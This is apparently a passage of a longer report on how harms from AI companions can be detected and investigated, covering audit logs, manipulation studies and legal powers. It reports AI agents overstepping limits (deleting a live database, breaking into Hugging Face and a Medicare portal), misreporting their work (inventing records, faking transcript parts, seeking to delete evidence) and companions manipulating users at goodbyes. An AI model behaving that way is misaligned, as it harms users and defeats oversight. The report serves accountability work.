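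Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. Masad also said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The Stack points out that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

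An empty database is easier to notice than 4,000 invented people, who look much like real ones. A single invented memory in a companion's notes would be even harder to notice. The agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could get his data back, which was what he most needed to know. He told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged its account. A user who asks her companion whether it cancelled her dinner could get an equally confident wrong answer. The evidence therefore has to come from ordinary software that logs each action as it happens.

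### Audit trails and the right to see your data

American drug regulation offers a good model for such a log. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires companies that keep electronic records for the regulator to have a secure, computer-generated audit trail that independently records the date and time of actions that create, modify or delete a record. "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information," so a technician who corrects a patient's blood pressure from 180 to 130 must leave both figures in the system. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the regulator review and copy it.

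The rule dates from 1997, but companies still implement it badly. Buta writes in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* that many teams reduce it to "we log who changed what, with a timestamp".

The rule wasn't written for companions, but it would suit them with a few additions. The log should show whether the user, the companion or the operator's staff made each change. It should also point to the message that prompted the change, since the drug rule doesn't mention reasons. For the woman with the missing dinner, a simplified log might read:

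1. 2 March: the user adds "Dinner with Priya, Friday 7 pm".
2. 3 March: the companion saves the note "Priya is a close friend".
3. 5 March: the companion deletes "Dinner with Priya, Friday 7 pm".
4. 5 March: the companion adds "Quiet night in, Friday 7 pm".
5. 6 March: the user adds "Call Mum, Saturday".

If the app showed her this log, she would spot the problem in seconds, but a regulator could read the same five lines and see nothing odd, because people often change their plans. This is a strong argument for showing a record's history to the user as well as to an oversight body.

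The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already gives users part of this. Under Article 15, a user can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, and the company normally has a month to respond. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so it covers her transcript, the companion's notes and probably a guess that she is lonely. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected. If the company has passed the wrong data to someone else, Article 19 generally requires it to tell them about the correction.

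These rights help much less with silent changes. The copy shows what the company holds now, so a user can discover that a note has changed only if she also has an older copy. Article 15 doesn't expressly entitle her to a history of edits. She also has to suspect something before she asks. An operator could solve most of this with a page in the app that lists every change to the companion's notes and has a button to undo each one.

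Correcting an opinion is harder than correcting a fact. The operator can easily fix the name of a user's sister, but if a note says the user "seems happier at home", the user and the operator may disagree about whether it is accurate. The operator could at least record the user's disagreement beside the note, so that the companion takes it into account.

### A five-entry hash chain

A log is only useful if nobody can rewrite it without being detected. A hash chain makes changes detectable by giving each entry a code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code.

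Real systems use long codes, but two digits are enough to show how this works. Suppose software turns the text of each calendar entry above into a number. It then calculates the entry's code by multiplying the previous entry's code by 7, adding the new entry's number and keeping the last two digits. The first entry has no previous code, so its code is its number, 41. The second entry's number is 18, and 7 × 41 + 18 = 305, so its code is 05.

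Suppose someone at the company tries to hide what the companion did by changing entry 3 from "the companion deletes" to "the user deletes". The entry's number then changes from 62 to 29.

| Entry | Original number | Original code | Number after the edit | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User adds the dinner | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 2. Companion saves a note | 18 | 05 | 18 | 05 |
| 3. Companion deletes the dinner | 62 | 97 | 29 | 64 |
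| 4. Companion adds a quiet night in | 36 | 15 | 36 | 84 |
| 5. User adds a call | 90 | 95 | 90 | 78 |

He changed only entry 3, but the codes of entries 3, 4 and 5 are all different. If he leaves the old codes in place, anyone who repeats the calculation will find that entry 3 doesn't match its code. If he updates only that code, entry 4 won't match its own, and so on to the end of the log.

He can get around this by recalculating all three codes. The log will then be consistent, and nobody who looks only at it can tell that it is false. Someone outside his control therefore needs a copy of the latest code. If the app emailed the code 95 to the user on 6 March, she or an investigator can see that the log now ends in 78 instead. They could also use the copy to detect the change if he deleted entry 5, which would leave the first four codes intact.

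A copy protects only the entries made before the operator sent it, so the operator should send a new one often, perhaps every night. Sending copies costs almost nothing, and a regulator could hold the codes for millions of users without being able to read anyone's calendar. With two-digit codes, about one forged entry in a hundred would match by luck. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64-character codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same code.

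A hash chain, like a signed version record, can't expose an entry that was false from the start. For example, a user might type "I'm too tired for all this" and the companion might take it as a request to cancel dinner. If the software logs "the user asked to cancel", calculates the code and sends out a copy, every later check will succeed. Replit's 4,000 fictional people would also have passed if software had logged them as they appeared. To find errors like these, someone has to compare the log with the transcript or ask the user.

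Keeping everything also prevents users from deleting messages they regret, which Article 17 of the GDPR often gives them the right to do. A better design hashes each entry's text separately and builds the chain from those hashes. The operator can then delete the text and keep its hash without breaking the chain. The log should also record who asked for the deletion, or an operator could destroy embarrassing evidence and blame the user.

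### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Behaviour is harder to investigate because there is no log of what a user would have done without the companion, so researchers use experiments. The most direct evidence on companions comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which studied what happens when users say goodbye.

The researchers first audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and checked them for emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or ignoring the goodbye. They found it in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai, an average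 of 37.4 per cent across the five apps. They found none in the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish.

The audit doesn't show that the five companies wanted these replies. A base model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might produce clingy goodbyes without being instructed to. That would be a hidden ability that the operator could have found with an afternoon of testing.

To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

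| Reply to the farewell | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Says it wants to tell the user one more thing | 98 | 3.60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |

People were randomly assigned to the replies, so the replies must have caused most of these differences. Curiosity and anger explained some of the effect, but enjoyment explained none. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after a five-minute chat.

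An extra minute and a half is a small effect, and it came from a single conversation with a stranger. In the last experiment, which matters most for detection, 1,137 people each read and rated one of these exchanges. They found "one more thing" more manipulative than a neutral reply, but it made them no more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others about it. An operator or regulator that relied on complaints could easily miss the tactic that kept people in the conversation longest.

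### Loneliness over four weeks

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI, looked at changes over a longer period in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups.

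On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it caused either change or whether something else did, such as holidays or the time of year. This is a real problem, because loneliness also fell in the control group of an earlier one-week experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) was better designed to rule out other causes, because it assigned some people to chat with Replika and others to an activity without AI.

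Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to chat. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month might have led someone both to use ChatGPT more and to feel lonelier.

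The researchers did randomise the choice of voice, which had a clearer effect on behaviour. People given the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those who typed. At equal levels of use, people in the voice groups were also slightly less lonely than those who typed, but that comparison is less reliable because the voices had changed how long people chatted. Still, an operator that switched its users from text to an engaging voice could reasonably expect them to spend more time on the app, whether or not anybody noticed.

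### Opinions and donations

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change what people think and do. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy question with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. Others had a neutral chat with an AI for comparison. Everyone rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

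AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans tested. They outperformed 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The models seemed to win by making more factual claims, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

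When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the effects had mostly faded. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain such effects. This is the biggest uncertainty for companions, which may talk to the same person every day and whose users often trust them.

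An investigator who arrives ten months after a single attempt at persuasion would therefore be looking for a remaining effect of about two points in a hundred. Researchers needed thousands of people to measure an effect that small, and no one could detect it in a single user. Asking users whether the companion misled them wouldn't help much either, because in these experiments the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied.

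### Why screening individual users fails

A companion steers a user when it pushes her into doing something she otherwise wouldn't have done. A program that screens each user for signs of steering might look for people who suddenly spend more, see fewer friends or change their opinions, but many people do these things for ordinary reasons.

Suppose a companion has steered 1 user in 1,000, and a test catches 90 per cent of these users while wrongly flagging only 5 per cent of everyone else. On a service with 100,000 users:

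- The companion has steered 100 users, and the test flags 90 of them.
- It hasn't steered the other 99,900, but the test flags 4,995 of them.

The test flags 5,085 people, but only 90 of them, about 1.8 per cent, are flagged correctly. More than 98 per cent of the flags are wrong, even though the test sounds accurate. For half its flags to be correct, the test would have to wrongly flag only about 0.09 per cent of unaffected users instead of 5 per cent.

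Repeating the test on the people it flagged wouldn't help much, because its mistakes wouldn't be random. A man who has stopped seeing his friends because of a divorce will look just as withdrawn next week. If the mistakes were random, the second test would flag 81 steered users and about 250 others, so roughly a quarter of the people flagged would have been steered.

The result depends heavily on how common steering is. If the companion had steered one user in ten, the same test would be correct for two-thirds of the users it flagged. But steering that common would be much easier to find by other means. The assumed accuracy is also generous, because to check the test, researchers would need a group of people they already knew a companion had steered.

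### Comparing groups

Comparing large groups of users who received different versions of the companion works better. If the operator assigns the versions at random, illness, holidays and divorces should affect the groups about equally. Operators already do this when they try an update on some of their users, so they may have the best evidence without having checked it for harm.

Suppose 50,000 users get the old version and another 50,000 get the new one. In one week, 20 per cent of those with the old version cancel a plan with a friend, compared with 21 per cent of those with the new one. The test used earlier for farewells gives *z* ≈ 3.9, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The update seems to have caused about 500 extra people to cancel, although nobody can tell which of the 10,500 people who cancelled with the new version they were.

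As with the farewell test, a rare effect is easy to miss. If the update made only 1 user in 1,000 cancel, the operator would need about 1.2 million users in each group for a 50% chance of detecting it.

Rare steering is much easier to detect in rare behaviour. Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 people with the old version spend more than $200 on virtual gifts for their companion in a week, and 100 of the 50,000 with the new version do. The update has again affected only 1 user in 1,000, but now *z* ≈ 4.1. If the update didn't put anyone off buying, about half of the 100 big spenders would have spent the money anyway, so the chance that it made the difference for any one of them is roughly 50 per cent, far higher than the 1.8 per cent in the previous example.

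An operator that hasn't randomised an update may still have released it in stages. If Android users got it on 1 March and iPhone users on 1 April, an investigator can compare how each group's behaviour changed during March. This is weaker evidence than a randomised release would give, because the two groups may differ in other ways, but the comparison accounts for anything that affects everyone, such as the weather.

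### Reading transcripts around an update

Comparing groups can show that an update changed what people did, but not what the companion said to them. Someone has to read transcripts to find that out, and knowing the update's date saves them from searching years of conversation. An investigator could take 500 random farewells from the fortnight before the update and 500 from the fortnight after it, all from users who were active in both periods. She should remove the dates before giving the transcripts to two readers, so that they don't know which came after the update. The readers can then sort the companion's replies into categories agreed in advance. De Freitas and colleagues sorted replies this way, using six tactics as categories, and their two coders agreed on nearly every reply.

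If the operator has kept the old version, the investigator can also give it the same conversations and compare its next replies with the new version's. Any consistent difference would have to come from the companion, since the users' words are identical.

Transcripts are also the best evidence in a single person's case. Suppose they show that in February a companion never discouraged a woman from going out, but that it did so eleven times after an update on 1 March. That would be strong evidence that the companion's behaviour had changed, but weaker evidence that the companion caused her to stay in, because she might have had flu. Her own account, her calendar and the results for other users would help to establish the cause.

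### The privacy cost

All of these methods except simulated users require someone to look at what real people do or say in private. Researchers treat companion-style conversations as too sensitive to publish. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't share their participants' chats because of research ethics restrictions. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts, partly because the rest often contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled by how far they shifted someone's opinion could help train more persuasive models.

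Monitoring behaviour may also require the operator to collect new data. To learn whether users are seeing less of their friends, the operator needs to know who those friends are and when they meet, so it could end up tracking users' social lives to prove that it hadn't harmed them.

It makes sense to start with simulated chats, the least intrusive method. The audit of farewells found manipulation in five apps without using anyone's private conversations, so a regulator has little excuse for reading real chats first. The next step is comparing groups, which needs only totals for each version, and the operator can calculate these without giving anyone's name to an outsider. Reading real transcripts is sometimes necessary, but a random sample of a few hundred farewells, with names removed and a date for deletion, exposes far less than an open-ended search. Even with names removed, someone who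 describes her job, her town and her sister's illness may be easy to recognise. Asking users for permission would help with that, although people who agree may differ from those who don't.

Screening every user is the most intrusive and least accurate method. In the example above, an operator that followed up every flag would read the private conversations of about 55 unaffected people for each steered user it found. If the screening worked well, the operator would also have a list of the users who are easiest to steer, which would help anyone in the company who wanted to sell them something.

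## Who investigates afterwards, and with what powers

Suppose a 15-year-old seriously harms himself, and his mother finds a message on his phone in which his AI companion told him not to burden her with how he felt. She wants to know why the companion wrote this and whether it made any difference. An investigator can probably learn why from the operator's records. Nobody will ever know for certain whether the message made a difference, but an investigator can get much closer with a complete record than with one screenshot. The investigation therefore depends heavily on what the operator has kept and who can compel it to hand the records over.

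### Reconstructing what the companion did

A forensic reviewer (anyone who uses preserved evidence to reconstruct what a system did) should start by preventing further loss of evidence. She asks the operator to suspend automatic deletion on the boy's account and to copy the transcript, the companion's notes about him, the filter logs, and the exact model, system prompt and tools in use that night. She hashes each file so she can later show that nobody has altered it.

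A model's public name doesn't identify the version, because developers update models without renaming them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. People also get names wrong. A federal ruling quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* refers to "GPT-o4", presumably GPT-4o.

The reviewer then needs secure access to the files. The operator can host them, but its staff shouldn't choose which ones she sees. As few people as possible should read the boy's conversations. If the operator rents its model from a developer, she needs that developer's cooperation too.

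Next she puts the messages, memory changes, filter alerts and software updates on one timeline. An audit trail makes this step much quicker. She has to allow for time zones, because servers often use universal time. A message the boy read in California at 11.40 pm on 3 March may appear in the server's log at 7.40 am on 4 March. She might find that the operator changed the system prompt two days earlier, or that a filter flagged the boy's message and nobody acted on the flag.

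She can now give the model the recorded conversation up to the worrying message, with the same system prompt and memory, and have it write the next reply a few hundred times. Restarting the conversation from the beginning would be of little use, because the boy isn't there to answer and a simulated boy would soon take it somewhere else.

The replies will vary because the model chooses its words partly by chance. If the worrying kind of reply comes up 2 per cent of the time, 50 reruns will miss it about 36 per cent of the time (0.98^50), while 200 reruns will miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. A few harmless reruns are therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't give such replies. Reruns can also differ because a web search returns new results, the system prompt includes today's date, or the companion's notes have changed since. Even at the lowest temperature, small differences in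 the hardware's calculations can change a word, which may change everything after it.

If the reviewer has the model's weights, she can also calculate how probable the recorded reply was, word by word. A reply far less probable than the model's usual ones suggests she has the wrong version, an incomplete prompt or an altered transcript.

The reviewer tests other explanations by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the companion discourages a boy from talking to his mother in 24 of 200 reruns with nothing changed. It does so in 22 of 200 with the previous week's system prompt, but in only 3 of 200 after she removes a note from its memory that "his mother gets upset easily". The note is a much better explanation than the new prompt, and the reviewer can check in the transcript whether the boy ever said this about his mother.

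She also has to consider causes outside the software, such as bullying at school or an illness that began before he downloaded the app. Her report should state her confidence in each finding separately. She might be almost certain that the companion sent the message, fairly confident that the note made the message more likely, and unable to say whether the boy would have hurt himself anyway.

### Retired models and deleted chats

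If the model version no longer exists, nobody can rerun the conversation on it, and rerunning it on the next version would test a different model. Investigators may also be unable to use a closed commercial model that still exists. OpenAI has presumably kept GPT-4o's weights, but an outside expert can't use them without the company's help. With an open-weight model, the expert may be able to download the exact version years later.

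Losing the chats is worse, because the reviewer has nothing to rerun. A user may delete his messages out of embarrassment, or a parent may close the account before thinking about evidence.

According to The National Law Review, Adam's Law requires an operator to preserve relevant conversation records for at least three years if it knows that a child user has died or seriously self-harmed based on chatbot conversations. The duty also applies after the operator has warned a parent about a credible and imminent threat. The operator can't delete the child's account in the meantime, and must notify a parent if practicable. Most of the law's requirements, apparently including this one, take effect on 1 July 2027.

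The duty doesn't cover adult users, and families can't sue over a breach of it. An operator that never hears about a death has no reason to keep any records, though the law also requires a way for third parties to report incidents to the operator. The term "conversation records" doesn't clearly cover the model version or system prompt, so a reviewer could have a complete transcript but no way to rerun the conversation on the same system.

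A three-year retention period may also be too short. California generally lets someone injured as a child sue until two years after turning 18. A child who survives an injury at 13 could therefore sue at 19, three years after the operator may have lawfully deleted the records.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the authorities of the country where they happened. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, or 10 days for a death. They can send an incomplete report and complete it later. They must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

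This limit matters because a careful engineer will want to fix the problem immediately. If a companion has just encouraged a child to keep secrets, she may be right to rewrite the system prompt that evening. Article 73 allows the change once the provider has informed the authorities. Saving an exact copy of the system first would largely remove the conflict between protecting users and preserving evidence.

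Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it won't cover most companions. The Act counts a system as high-risk if it serves one of a list of purposes, such as screening job applicants, or forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The list includes emotion recognition but not companionship. As with the Act's notice rule, emotion recognition probably covers a companion that analyses a user's voice but not one that only exchanges text, so Article 73 probably won't apply to a text-only companion, even after a death.

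The EU also postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 has little practical effect until then, because it depends on the high-risk category. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This duty could cover a death involving a companion built on one of the largest models, but the model's developer may know nothing about the companion's user.

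### What each investigator can demand

Preserved records are useful only to someone who can get them. The main investigators have very different powers:

| Investigator | What it can compel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US civil court | Relevant documents, logs and sworn testimony | Somebody has to sue, and the case can take years |
| Coroner in England and Wales | Documents and witnesses | Can't decide liability, and has little hold over a company abroad |
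| EU data-protection authority | Personal data, explanations, and access to premises and equipment | Decides whether a company used data lawfully, not what caused an injury |
| FTC, the US consumer regulator | Documents, written answers and testimony | Chooses its own cases and looks for unlawful practices |
| Reviewer invited by the company | Nothing | Depends on what the company agrees to show |

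A coroner can investigate a death without the family having to sue anyone. The coroner can also send a company a report on preventing future deaths, and the company has 56 days to reply. But there is no inquest if the user survives, and in the United States coroners mostly establish the medical cause of death.

Data-protection authorities can punish a company without proving that its companion hurt anybody. Italy's authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025. These authorities can do less for bereaved families, because the GDPR doesn't cover the data of people who have died, though individual countries can make their own rules for it.

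Courts have the strongest powers over evidence, as a copyright case about ChatGPT shows. News organisations wanted logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles, and a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of law* (2025) objected that, by the plaintiffs' own account, only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of these, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, could support their claim. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

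OpenAI had a reasonable point about privacy, since almost everyone in the sample had nothing to do with the dispute. A companion case would usually need far fewer conversations, because the family is asking about one person. But if a family wanted to show that a companion had treated thousands of other teenagers the same way, the same privacy dispute would arise over more intimate conversations.

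The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the order excluded temporary and deleted chats. In July 2026, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) alleged that OpenAI had failed to preserve output logs. The motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying of the plaintiffs' articles. A remedy like this gives companies a strong reason to keep evidence, because losing it can hurt their case more than producing it would.

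### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives claimants a similar remedy. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and is due to apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A companion that launched earlier may come under the new rules if it is substantially modified.

If the boy and his mother lived in Dublin and sued the operator, they would first have to show that their claim was plausible, perhaps with the message on his phone and his medical records. The court could then order the operator to disclose relevant evidence, such as its version records and safety tests, while protecting trade secrets. If the operator refused, the court would presume that the companion was defective.

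A claimant would normally still have to prove that the defect caused the injury. But the court can presume this too if the injury is typical of such a defect. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The operator can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

For companions, the directive's most important limit is that it covers psychological harm only if the harm is medically recognised, so a user who became depressed might have a claim but one who only became lonelier wouldn't. The duty to disclose also covers only evidence at the company's disposal. A company that erased its logs under an ordinary deletion policy could argue that it isn't withholding anything, so a disclosure rule also needs a rule requiring companies to preserve evidence.

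### Two disputes over chat logs

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, who died at 16. His parents are suing OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI denies causing his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

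Both sides have his chats, so they disagree mostly about what the chats show. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the lawsuit quoted "selective portions" that needed more context. It filed the transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public, but the family later chose to keep only some sealed.

Neither side's evidence is enough by itself. A few terrible replies don't show what the rest of the conversation was like, and a chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times but undo the effect with what it wrote next. A reviewer would need to read what came before and after each recommendation, and check whether the recommendations became rarer as the conversations went on.

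Requests for context can also intrude deeply on a family's life. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family Whose Son Was Allegedly Killed*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI asked for details of Adam's funeral, including a list of attendees. A defendant is entitled to look for other causes of the death, and mourners may know of some, but a request like this could deter other grieving parents from suing.

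In the second dispute, the families say they don't have the full record. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, as Fortune (2025) reported. In a separate suit, his own estate claims that ChatGPT told him his mother's printer was a surveillance device, according to Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*.

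Soelberg had posted some of his conversations online, and his son found videos of him scrolling through them. When Soelberg's estate sued in December, its lawyers were still looking for transcripts from the days before the killing. NewsX's *Elon Musk Vs Sam Altman* reported that OpenAI had declined to give Adams's estate the full chat history. According to Storyboard18's *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability*, OpenAI called the case deeply tragic and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. The company also said ChatGPT is designed to calm distressed users and encourage them to seek help in the real world.

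Some caution is fair, because the messages were Soelberg's and a company shouldn't give a man's private conversations to anyone who asks. A court can protect his privacy by restricting who reads them. So far, the public has seen only what a deluded man chose to post, which could make ChatGPT look better or worse than the full record would.

OpenAI also asked the federal court to stop the Soelberg estate's suit because of the other suit in state court. In April 2026, the judge let both continue. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT's behaviour caused Adams's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

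### What OpenAI let outside reviewers see

A company can invite reviewers in long before a court would order it to disclose anything. OpenAI did this after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the review by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The agents weren't companions, but the review shows how much an invited investigator can learn.

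OpenAI first offered the reviewers two days on its premises and later extended this to six. They received about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Few outsiders have had access like this to a leading AI company's records so soon after an incident.

But the reviewers couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant the reviewers couldn't rerun anything on it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset.

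OpenAI found the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way tends to leave out agents that behaved differently. After the reviewers pointed this out, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. Wijk and colleagues revised their report significantly as a result. An operator that searched a dead user's chats for the word "suicide" could unintentionally create the same problem.

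To check that the second set was nearly complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had small gaps, and none showed the time of each action, so the reviewers had to estimate the times.

Agents had faked small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and some had looked for ways to delete evidence. The reviewers found no case where an agent had succeeded, but they couldn't rule it out.

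There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An investigator could reduce this risk by using another company's model, if the company under investigation allowed its records to be shared externally.

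OpenAI also set the limits of the review. The reviewers could examine what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned repairs would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the reviewers said they had noted any important removals. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

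This kind of review could help a companion operator find out what went wrong. It would be a poor substitute for a compulsory investigation after a death, because the operator could exclude the question the family would most want answered, which is whether the safeguards were adequate.

### The cost of finding out late

An outside investigator can't preserve anything before somebody tells her there is something to investigate. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from official emails and text messages:

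- **19 June:** the agent gets into the portal.
- **12 August:** OpenAI has documented the incident by this date, after a review of past tests.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips.
- **11 September:** staff at Services Australia notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** they confirm the weakness and take the portal offline.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it.

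OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after the company documented it. The portal stayed online with the same weakness throughout. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Part of the delay was on the Australian side, which then took another five days to confirm the problem and nine to tell the prime minister's office.

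The breach seems to have done little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and officials rated the impact as low. But this was partly luck. Services Australia also had to check its own logs to see whether OpenAI's account was complete. If a companion service permanently erased chats 30 days after a user deleted them, a delay of 83 days could leave investigators with no deleted chats to check.

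OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it is "better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company disclosed a later hack much faster, telling the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

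Article 73 allows a company to send a short first notice and a fuller one later. This seems clearly better than staying silent until the company is sure of its facts, although early reports will contain mistakes and an official who receives too many may stop reading them carefully. The first notice also has to go to someone who will read it that day.

### Should there be a standing investigator?

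Some people want a permanent body that can investigate AI incidents without an invitation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, and suggested making this access compulsory for incidents above a set severity.

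The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an attractive model because it can demand evidence but doesn't punish anyone. It looks for causes and recommends changes, while other agencies make the rules and courts decide who pays damages. Engineers may be more open with an investigator who isn't trying to fine their employer.

CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the Australian government accepted every recommendation of a review into the Medicare case in November 2026. It plans to introduce a law next year that would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, where an AI system does things its makers didn't intend. A new regulator would test models and impose significant penalties. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies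 that report on time can expect some protection from those penalties, which should reduce the incentive to keep quiet.

HeadTopics also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation into the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. A standing investigator with the power to start its own inquiries would not have needed a formal report.

Courts and regulators can already investigate, but a lawsuit tends to examine one family's case, often years later, and may end in a private settlement that leaves the cause unexplained. A standing investigator could compare deaths across different apps and notice if they involved the same base model.

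Cost is a harder problem. In October, Information Age reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing possible incidents, with about 7,000 specialised chips and around 50 petabytes of data. No public investigator will match that. A case involving a single companion user wouldn't require it, since the user's whole history might fit on a phone. But the investigator would still need staff who understand both software and suicide, and such people are rare.

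The number of cases is another difficulty, since air crashes are rare and obvious but a companion service might receive thousands of complaints a week. An investigator could limit itself to deaths, serious self-harm and patterns affecting many users. This would leave out slow harms, such as a user losing touch with friends, because there is no single event to investigate. A regulator could study those harms better by comparing groups of people.

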